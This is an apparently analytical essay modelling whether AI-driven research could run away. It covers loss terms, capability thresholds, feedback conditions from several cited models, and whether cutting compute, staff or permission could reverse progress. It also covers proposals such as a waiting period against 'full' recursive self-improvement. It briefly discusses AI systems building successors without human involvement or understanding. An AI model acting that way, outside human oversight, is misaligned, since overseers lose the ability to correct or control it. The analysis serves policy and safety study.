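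**Changes of hardware.** Programmers tune AI code to particular chips, and the tuned code can be less efficient on a new chip. Much of this tuning goes into attention, the operation by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. FlashAttention-2, a popular attention program, ran at up to 70 per cent of the maximum speed of Nvidia's A100 chip, according to VentureBeat's *FlashAttention-3 unleashes the power of H100 GPUs for LLMs*. It reached only 35 per cent of the maximum on the newer H100, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024).

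The next change, from Nvidia's H100 to its B200, caused similar trouble. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashAttention-4* that the B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but did not speed up the calculation of exponentials, which attention also needs. Code that had balanced the two on the H100 was now out of balance, and some of its instructions would not run on the new chip. The team had to redesign the calculation, partly by computing exponentials differently, and reached 71 per cent of the chip's maximum speed.

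These are real losses of S, since the software gets less out of each unit of computing. But the H100's maximum speed is about three times the A100's, so even the untuned code ran about one and a half times as fast on the new chip. A laboratory that kept its old chips would lose nothing. The loss affects only code written for a particular chip, not training methods or data.

A more radical change of hardware could set research back further. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. If so, many of today's methods might work poorly on a very different kind of chip. Hooker also thinks specialised chips make it increasingly costly to explore other ideas, which would discourage laboratories from making such a change.

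AI can already repair some of this damage. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an AI agent started from slow, general-purpose code and wrote new attention programs for Nvidia's two latest generations of chips without using Nvidia's libraries. The new programs ran 1.10 times as fast as the fastest existing programs on the older generation and 1.07 times as fast on the newer. If stronger AI repairs its code faster, m falls as S rises. That would be an Allee effect acting through the death rate, as happens when a larger herd defends itself better.

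**Lost staff knowledge.** Some of a laboratory's knowledge is in its staff's heads, such as how to rescue a failing training run. If they leave or forget, the laboratory gets less out of the same computing power. This loss passes the test because staff would keep forgetting and retiring even if research stopped.

Evidence on how fast organisations forget comes mainly from factories. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that the cost of building an aircraft depended on the manufacturer's past experience, but that this experience depreciated over time and only part of it carried over to the next generation of the aircraft. This depreciating stock of experience is almost exactly what m describes.

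Later studies found much weaker effects from forgetting. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski studied strikes at two American aircraft makers, when assembly workers were away but managers stayed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that costs rose slightly around the strikes and quickly returned to normal. When the three economists also allowed for shortages of parts, they found a much smaller role for forgetting. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) examines another well-known case, American shipbuilding in the Second World War, and concludes that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

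The loss is probably smaller still in AI, where much of the knowledge is in code that anyone at the laboratory can run again. Researchers who move to a competitor also take their knowledge with them, so their old laboratory loses more than the field does. Skills that only a few people have are the most likely to be lost. In Henrich's model of Tasmanian toolmaking, skills decline when there are too few learners, and Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that this result holds under a more cautious assumption about how skill varies between people. Such an effect would make m depend on H, the number of people, but it would not by itself give AI a critical level of capability.

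**Errors in self-generated data.** *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as inevitable if developers train only on earlier models' output. But *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that the error stays bounded if developers keep all the earlier data.

The errors build up only when somebody trains a new model, so they would stop building up if research stopped. If a new model is worse, the laboratory can also keep using the old one. Eth and Davidson list the ability to return to saved copies among the advantages AI researchers would have over people. A failed training run is therefore more like an egg that doesn't hatch than an adult that dies. It wastes effort and lowers research output but leaves S unchanged. S would fall only if developers failed to notice the damage or had deleted the models and data needed to undo it.

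Investors who lose patience can cut both the number of researchers and the computing available to AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. If growth disappoints, this loop could run in reverse. But the algorithms remain, so a laboratory that loses half its chips has a smaller b and a lower total capability, but the same S.

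Chips wear out. Standard growth models include this kind of loss, and in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) physical capital depreciates every year but ideas do not. A funding crisis could therefore start a decline in computing, and perhaps create a threshold level of investment. If funders withdrew everything, research would stop even in a model with no loss term, but S would stay where it was and growth would resume from the same point when the money came back.

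Of these candidates, then, only hardware changes and lost know-how clearly reduce S, and neither effect seems large. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result in pretraining, the main stage of training, to a third each year. That is a growth rate of about 1.1 per year after losses. If losses were 0.1 per year, research would be contributing 1.2, and that contribution would have to fall by more than nine tenths before progress stalled.

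### A stall in the worked example

The worked example stalls only if the loss term is much larger. Suppose m = 0.7, so that S would halve in one unit of time if research stopped. Growth before losses falls as low as 0.63, so losses exceed gains when S is between 4 and 25, and the two balance at those endpoints.

Below 4, S grows because easy ideas more than make up for the losses. Between 4 and 25 it shrinks, so a laboratory in this range drifts back to 4. Progress stalls there even though everyone is still working, because each new improvement only replaces a lost one. At that point, AI supplies 29 per cent of the labour. Above 25, where AI supplies more than 71 per cent, growth is positive again and keeps rising.

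S = 25 is therefore a level threshold. A laboratory that starts at S = 26 grows to infinity in about 23 units of time, while one that starts at S = 24 falls to 9 in about 27.

| Loss term m | S stalls at | S runs away above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no stall | no threshold |
| 0.65 | about 6 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 | about 42 |
| 1.0 | about 1.3 | about 79 |

As losses fall, the stall point and the threshold move towards each other. They meet at S = 10 and disappear once m drops below 0.63. In the hunted population, the fold caused a collapse because the threshold met the upper state. Here it meets the stalled state, so S can grow.

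Without human researchers, growth is 0.1√S − 0.7 and the threshold rises to 49. A software level below that decays towards zero, as in a population with a strong Allee effect and no immigrants. At S = 30, software would shrink, although it would grow with human help. In this all-AI version, even a tiny m creates a threshold, at S = 100m², because proportional gains approach zero at low S while proportional losses stay the same.

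A loss term, too, can create a threshold only if r is above 1. Suppose m = 0.7 and β = 1.25, which makes r = 0.8, and the other values are as before. Growth before losses then falls steadily as S rises and crosses 0.7 only once, at about S = 1.5. Any laboratory that starts above or below this level settles there, so progress stalls whatever its starting capability.

### A plateau that ends

With m = 0.7 and r = 2 again, more human researchers can remove the threshold. The lowest growth rate before losses is 2√(0.1H), which exceeds 0.7 once H passes 1.225, so the stall disappears when human labour rises by 22.5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A laboratory that doubled its research staff every year would add 22.5 per cent in less than four months. A larger m would take longer to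 overcome, because the human labour required grows with the square of m.

Just past the fold, S changes slowly, as the hunted population did. At H = 1.3 there is no balance point left, but growth near S = 13 is only about 0.02 per unit of time. S takes about 48 units to climb from 4 to 25, compared with about 2.4 without losses. For half of those 48 units, S is between 9 and 16, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it had reached its ceiling. After S passes 25, it goes to infinity in the model within another 12 units, although neither the researchers nor the chips have changed.

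Mathematicians call this slow stretch a ghost, because the system slows down where the balance points used to be. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) describes ghosts as one cause of long-lasting temporary states in ecology, neuroscience and cell biology. The delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance past the fold, a law that *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) derives for a simple ecological system. In the worked example, H = 1.3 is 0.075 above the fold. If that margin is cut to a quarter, the time S takes to get from near zero to its runaway roughly doubles, from about 67 units to about 139.

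### An upper limit on software

No real quantity grows to infinity, and we can already identify limits for some kinds of software. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program runs at half a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. They also consider systems in which AI can improve only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half the computing, cutting one's computing to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI progress might then come in spurts that end when AI can make no further improvements to the part it can change.

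A simple way to add a limit is to multiply the research term by (1 − S/K), where K is the highest software level that any algorithm could reach. With H = 1, m = 0.7 and K = 1,000, the stall point falls slightly, from 4 to about 3.9, and the threshold rises from 25 to about 28. Above the threshold, growth speeds up until S is about 320 and then slows, and S settles at about 747, where losses again cancel gains. The curve now has the same shape as the curve for an Allee population with a few immigrants.

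If K is below about 260, the threshold disappears. Ideas become hard to find so early that AI labour never makes up for the losses, and S settles below 4 from any starting point. A runaway therefore needs both strong returns to research and enough room for improvement above the threshold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proves a related result for a model with no loss term. If what a line of research can achieve has a finite limit, and the benefit AI brings to its own development stays bounded, improvements must stop amplifying each other before the limit is reached. A major new architecture could raise the limit and let the amplification start again.

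With a limit in place, growth can stop at either of two levels, one near 4 and the other near 747. From inside a laboratory, both would look like a plateau on which hard work brings no progress. Raising human labour from 1 to 1.3 lifts the upper plateau only from about 747 to 748, but the same increase lets a laboratory stuck near 4 climb, slowly at first, all the way to the upper plateau.

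## Is the threshold a capability level or a strength of feedback?

Two parameters produced the threshold at S = 25 in the worked example. Returns to research above 1 made growth rise with the software level once AI supplied enough of the labour, and a large loss term pushed part of the growth curve below zero. A feedback threshold depends on the slope of that curve, and a level threshold depends on its height. Economists and computer scientists have published several conditions for runaway AI progress since 2025, nearly all about the slope.

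The two are easy to confuse because the slope can also turn upwards at a definite level, as it did at S = 10 in the worked example. The loss term lowers growth by the same amount at every level, so this turning point stays at S = 10 whether or not weaker systems would stall.

### Acceleration is positive density dependence

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining when the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with efficiency itself, with human labour and computing held fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is the software level S, so this is what ecologists call positive density dependence.

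Their test uses an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Here the elasticity, E, is the percentage rise in the amount that research adds to S each year when S rises by 1 per cent. The proportional growth rate is that yearly amount divided by S, so it changes by about E − 1 per cent. Growth speeds up if E is above 1 and slows down if E is below 1.

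E adds up the effects of every route by which the software level affects research. When a route has several steps, their elasticities multiply. If 1 per cent more efficiency gives 2 per cent more capability, and 1 per cent more capability gives 0.4 per cent more research output, AI's help contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to E. The rest of E comes from the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is weaker when ideas get harder to find.

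The same test works on animal populations. In the earlier example of a weak Allee effect, growth per head was 0.2(1 + N/20)(1 − N/100). The total elasticity is 1.25 at 20 animals and 0.25 at 60, so growth per head is accelerating at 20 and slowing at 60. Yet the population grows at 32 per cent per unit of time at both sizes, and it would also grow from a start of two animals.

A shrinking population can fit the verbal definition too. In the strong Allee example with a critical size of 20, growth per head is about −0.21 at 15 animals and −0.04 at 19. The rate rises with population size, as the definition requires, but the population is dying out at both sizes. Cunningham and colleagues' models have no loss term, so this case cannot arise.

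### How strong is the feedback now?

To estimate whether E exceeds 1, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With these values, growth accelerates if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so growth would accelerate if switching to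 it made the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, while reaching the threshold of 15 per cent would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold.

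But the threshold could be lower than 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would roughly double the returns to research and reduce the required gain to about 7 per cent per point, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns are below 1 and the required gain is above 15 per cent.

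An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points made research only 20 per cent more productive and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would be about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

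### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli argues that a single measure of AI progress can give the wrong answer, because AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do more kinds of research tasks, which he calls capability, and do each task with less computing power, which he calls efficiency.

Making AI more efficient is not enough on its own, because people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold, using Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Making AI more capable is not enough on its own either, because if AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the laboratory has to spread the same number of AI workers over more work.

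Both kinds of progress must have returns above 1 for what Tadepalli calls a software intelligence explosion. The returns for efficiency compare how fast AI gets cheaper to run with how fast research labour grows. AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52).

Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this estimate on the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and he estimates that each doubling automates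 about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He derives the 60 per cent from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, which may differ from the mix of work in a laboratory.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them, only the capability returns in 37 per cent, only the efficiency returns in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

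Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The estimate from Tadepalli's main source, based on the falling price of running open models, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another source's estimate, which includes only improvements that work equally well at small and large scale, is about 9 per cent a year. Using that figure alone would cut the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) calculated the same ratio, r, mainly from the cost of training models and estimated that it was between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists other central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Growth never speeds up if r is 0.83, but if r is 4 it starts to speed up once AI supplies a quarter of the research labour, compared with the 93 per cent that Tadepalli's own estimate implies.

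Tadepalli proves that technology in the model grows without limit whether or not it explodes. If the software level were approaching a ceiling, research would still add some positive amount to it each year, and those additions would eventually push it past the ceiling. The starting level affects when an explosion happens, but not whether it happens. The two conditions are therefore thresholds in the strength of feedback, and the model has no threshold in capability level.

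Tadepalli finds that an explosion is plausible, while Cunningham and colleagues find that feedback is currently too weak for one. Both can be right, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope of the growth curve where AI is now, and Tadepalli works out the slope it approaches at very high levels of technology. In the worked example without losses, E is only 0.83 at S = 5, but r is 2, so growth is certain to speed up after S = 10.

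### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev derives a similar number for AI research. Let x be AI capability on a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit means the same proportional fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks. Leaving out delays for the moment, progress follows

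dx/dt = c · f(x) · exp(Φ(x))

Here c is the basic productivity of research, f(x) falls as the remaining ideas get harder, and Φ(x) represents the help that AI gives. Three quantities determine how a small gain in capability changes the speed of progress:

- a is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of x if the laboratory could use all of AI's help.
- χ is the fraction of that help that survives testing, training and integration into the next system.
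- σ is the proportional fall in productivity per unit of x because ideas get harder to find.

A small gain Δx therefore raises the logarithm of the speed by χaΔx and lowers it by σΔx. Progress speeds up if χa is greater than σ, or equivalently if the reproduction number R = χa/σ is above 1. Because x is logarithmic, dx/dt is a proportional growth rate, so R > 1 marks the same change of slope as E > 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

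R also determines what happens to a small lead. If one laboratory is ahead of an otherwise identical one by a small amount ξ, and both are progressing at speed v, then

dξ/dt = v(χa − σ)ξ

The lead grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The speed v multiplies both terms, so hiring more people or buying more computing power can make progress faster without moving the threshold. A delay τ between an improvement and its effect on research doesn't move the threshold either, but it keeps the lead's growth rate from exceeding ln(R)/τ, however fast research becomes.

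**A case that crosses the threshold twice.** In Burtsev's main scenarios, χ rises with capability as 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), because stronger AI can take part in more of the development process. Ideas become harder as x approaches a limit of 1, with σ = β/(1 − x). If a = 3, β = 2 and k = 10, the reproduction number is

R = 1.5(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−10x))

It is 0.75 at x = 0, passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks at 1.06 near x = 0.20 and falls below 1 again at about x = 0.30. By x = 0.80 it is 0.30.

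Progress continues throughout. The system climbs from 0 to 0.11 in about three years while R is below 1, so it reaches the threshold without help, which a population below its critical size could not do. R then stays above 1 for about five years, but an observer would struggle to notice. If we ignore the delay, the speed of progress falls by about 2.5 per cent before x = 0.11, rises by about 2 per cent between 0.11 and 0.30, and then falls again. Even at the peak of R, a small lead grows by only about half a per cent a year and would take more than a century to double.

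Burtsev calls x = 0.5 artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and x = 0.8 artificial superintelligence. The table shows how long each scenario takes to reach these levels, starting in 2026 with a half-year delay, and the peak R calculated from the formula.

| Gain from AI, a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
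| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

With a = 0.5, R never gets near 1, but AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. The timing also doesn't change sharply as the highest R passes 1. If a were 2.8 instead of 3, R would stay just below 1, and the system would reach x = 0.5 only about half a year later. The large differences in timing come from how much help AI gives in total as capability rises.

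Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys and, because nobody has measured the other parameters, chose their values to show different patterns of growth. The years in the table are therefore not forecasts.

### When several loops join

A laboratory with R below 1 can belong to a group whose combined feedback is above 1. Suppose two laboratories read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and one unit of improvement at either leads to 0.8 units at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.3 units at the other. At either laboratory alone, the effects of an improvement would shrink by a fifth every round, but across the two together, one unit would become 1.1 units after one round, 1.21 after two and 1.33 after three.

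This works only if the improvements circulate. If knowledge flowed from the first laboratory to the second but none flowed back, the long-run factor would stay at 0.8 however much the second learned. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these transfers in a matrix, a table showing how strongly improvements at each laboratory affect research at every other. The long-run factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the number by which total improvement is eventually multiplied each round. A study of a single company could therefore find feedback too weak to amplify improvements even though the whole field is above the threshold.

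In one of Burtsev's invented scenarios, three organisations that are each below 1 share their advances freely and get from x = 0.5 to x = 0.8 in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the strongest of them starts exactly at 1 and the open group puts 20 per cent less effort into research.

Feedback can also pass through the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity,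 where growth becomes infinite.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that this condition also amounts to an eigenvalue above 1. Here the matrix shows how strongly software, data and the different uses of computing each speed up the growth of the others. If software research alone contributed 0.8 and loops through the economy added 0.3, the total would be above 1 even though software could not sustain acceleration by itself. Extra loops make the feedback threshold easier to reach, but they don't imply that progress would stop below it.

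### Why strong feedback may not last

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask what would happen if AI could fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If extra thinking can substitute for experiments, software progress explodes when r is above 1. If thinking and experiments are complements, so that more of one soon becomes useless without more of the other, the growing number of AI researchers eventually have too little computing power to test their ideas. An explosion would then require software progress to accelerate even with a fixed team of people, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

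Whitfill and Wu tested which case is closer to reality using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If laboratories can easily replace people with computing, computing per employee should have risen more than in proportion to the change in relative prices. They estimated that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing raised computing per employee by 2.58 per cent, which makes computing a good substitute for people.

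Their second estimate assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more computing, and its cost rose faster than wages. The same response is then estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make people and experiments almost perfect complements.

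The data cannot settle the choice between the two estimates. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the authors had to assume that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. The second estimate depends on the number of full-size experiments, which this assumption fixes in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

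Even with plenty of chips, researchers may not be able to work fully in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try each change before they know what to do next. Similarly, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating each other's work.

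In Trammell's model, research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not indefinitely. Even if estimates such as Tadepalli's 1.07 are accurate, they therefore don't show which of these outcomes to expect, because they come from years when a shortage of researchers was probably the tighter limit.

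The time each round of improvement takes also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however strong the feedback is. Ord shows that infinite growth in finite time requires both that the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total and that the gains add up without limit.

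He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI designs faster computers and then runs on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, which gives infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. The growth rate then stops rising, but speed still increases about 4,000-fold every year.

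Strong feedback can therefore fade while progress remains extremely fast. Ord thinks AI research would probably follow this pattern, with growth accelerating as AI replaces people, continuing at a high but steady rate, then levelling off as the remaining improvements run out. How far AI had advanced before the feedback weakened would matter more to people living through this than the feedback threshold.

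### Where a level threshold could enter

Ord's analysis also shows how all these conditions differ from a level threshold. For growth to keep outpacing any exponential, the rate of progress must rise more than in proportion to capability at high levels. It must also be positive at every level from the starting point upwards, which he calls the positivity condition. The worked example with m = 0.7 meets the first requirement, since growth keeps accelerating above S = 25. It fails the positivity condition between 4 and 25, so a laboratory that starts at 3 never reaches the levels where feedback is strong.

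The economic models meet the positivity condition because they represent diminishing returns by raising technology to a power. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this form can slow progress but never halt it. More flexible equations can easily produce a plateau. Tadepalli's model, for instance, has no level threshold because it assumes this form, so the lack of a threshold is not evidence that real laboratories cannot stall.

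A level threshold also has a practical advantage over a feedback threshold, because it does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a laboratory's systems are getting worse, they are getting worse on any scale that ranks systems in the same order, but whether growth is accelerating can depend on the scale. Suppose one measure of capability grows as e^(t²), where t is time. Its proportional growth rate, 2t, rises over time. The logarithm of the same measure grows as t², and its proportional growth rate, 2/t, falls. Ord gives a real example from chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who reports that AI has crossed a feedback threshold therefore has to specify which measure they used.

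Whitfill and Wu suggest in a footnote that algorithms lose some of their quality as laboratories train larger models, because methods that worked well for GPT-2 may work badly for GPT-4. This loss might produce a threshold in capability level, but they leave it out of their equations. Like the loss from changing chips, it would disappear if laboratories stopped training larger models.

One published model does contain a level threshold, although it is in capital rather than software. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, assume that an AI developer reinvests its earnings, while its equipment wears out and deploying AI costs money. If we leave out the deployment cost, the growth of capital K per unit of capital is

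pK^(ζ − 1) − δ

where p is the rate of reinvestment, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, and ζ measures the returns to capital. With p = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and ζ = 1.5, growth is zero at K = 4. Capital shrinks by about 2.7 per cent per unit of time at K = 3 and grows by about 2.4 per cent at K = 5. The balance point at 4 is unstable, exactly like the critical size of an animal population. Deployment costs that vary with capability turn this single point into a boundary across different combinations of capital and capability.

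The threshold exists only if ζ is above 1, which means that doubling the capital more than doubles the new capital it brings in. If ζ were 0.5, capital would settle at 0.25 from any starting amount. The model also leaves out outside investment. A steady inflow from investors has the same effect as immigration into an animal population, and in this example an inflow of 0.12 per unit of time is enough to remove the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, funds most of AI laboratories' spending.

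## Could crossing the threshold be undone?

With a loss term of 0.7, the worked example has a stalled state at S = 4 and a threshold at S = 25, so where a laboratory ends up can depend on its past. Because of this hysteresis, a temporary change that moves S across the threshold can start lasting growth or end growth for good, depending on the direction.

### Pushing and cutting

Suppose a laboratory stuck at S = 4 doubles its staff, which is more than enough to remove the stalled state. S reaches 25 in about seven units of time, and the extra people can then leave without stopping growth. At S = 30 with the original staff, software still improves by about 3 per cent per unit of time, and the rate is rising. If the extra people leave when S is only 20, S sinks back to 4. One laboratory can therefore be stalled while another with the same staff, chips and losses has runaway growth, because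 the second used to have a larger team.

Suppose a laboratory at S = 100 loses half the chips that run its AI researchers. This halves b, the AI labour it gets per unit of software, from 0.1 to 0.05, and raises the threshold from 25 to about 153. S had been growing at 40 per cent per unit of time and now shrinks at 10 per cent, towards a new stalled state at about 2.6. If the laboratory gets the chips back after reaching that state, S recovers only to 4.

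The cut has to last about 7.6 units, though, because S takes that long to fall from 100 to 25. A laboratory that gets its chips back sooner recovers. If it gets them back after five units, for example, S is still about 46 and returns to 100 in another 3.5 units.

At S = 200, the laboratory is above even the raised threshold of 153, so halving b slows its growth from 78 to 8 per cent per unit but does not reverse it. The table shows how large a cut in b would be needed to reverse growth at different levels of S, and how long an uninterrupted laboratory takes to reach those levels.

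| Software level S | Time since S = 30 | Smallest cut in b that makes S shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 6% |
| 50 | 7.3 | 21% |
| 100 | 10.1 | 40% |
| 200 | 11.3 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 13.0 | 93% |

For most of this period a moderate cut would be enough, but in the last three units the required cut rises from 40 to 93 per cent. Removing people has less effect by then. If a laboratory lost all its human researchers when S was between 25 and 49, it would start to shrink, but at S = 100 it would still grow at 30 per cent per unit.

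All of this depends on the loss term m being large. If m is zero, halving b at S = 100 lowers growth from 110 to 60 per cent per unit of time, and no cut to b, however large, makes S fall. If the cut lasts one unit, S reaches about 197 instead of 449. The laboratory then continues along its old path, about half a unit late.

Without losses, then, there is no threshold, but every gain is permanent. The claim that AI progress is hard to undo does not depend on the claim that weak systems stall. In fact, the two claims are in tension, because the durability of software makes progress hard to reverse but a stall unlikely.

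### What can people take away?

Governments and companies can withdraw computing power, staff, money or permission to use AI in research. These withdrawals change b and H in the growth equation, but none directly lowers S.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of this time horizon, but AI keeps improving. The model may exaggerate how much a computing slowdown would slow AI, because it assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

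Withdrawing permission could be more selective. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments and data centres develop ways to pause particular automated research jobs. A complete ban on AI labour would set b to zero and leave the research to people. In the worked example, S would then settle at about 2.

That fall is the least realistic part of the example, because real laboratories seem to lose little of their software level over time. If the loss rate were 0.1 per year, one unit of time in the example would be seven years, and the fall from 100 to 25 would take more than 50 years, even if research slowed enough for software to get worse. A cut in computing or permission would therefore slow a real laboratory, as the equation predicts, but would probably not return it to an earlier level.

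Human skill may be less durable than software. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems. Their concern is oversight, but the same loss would reduce H. Suppose H had fallen to 0.5 by the time a government suspended AI research and later allowed it again. With m = 0.7, the laboratory would need S above 38, rather than 25, to resume growth. Relying on AI would therefore have a lasting effect, though this effect could cause a stall only if software losses were also large.

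A restriction may also have no lasting effect. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, progress is unusually fast after a limit on the computing used for training if the limit ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up with where they would have been. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms during the restriction and then use them all in the first big training run after it ends. This is the opposite of hysteresis, because the laboratory returns to its old path instead of staying where the restriction left it.

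*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may gain no time during that period, or even lose some. It therefore favors limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap on computing that rises at a chosen rate. If AI had a strong Allee effect, an early pause would be far more effective, because a smaller cut would make weaker systems decline.

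### A waiting period for new models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed limiting the feedback itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

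*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion of a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei still opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

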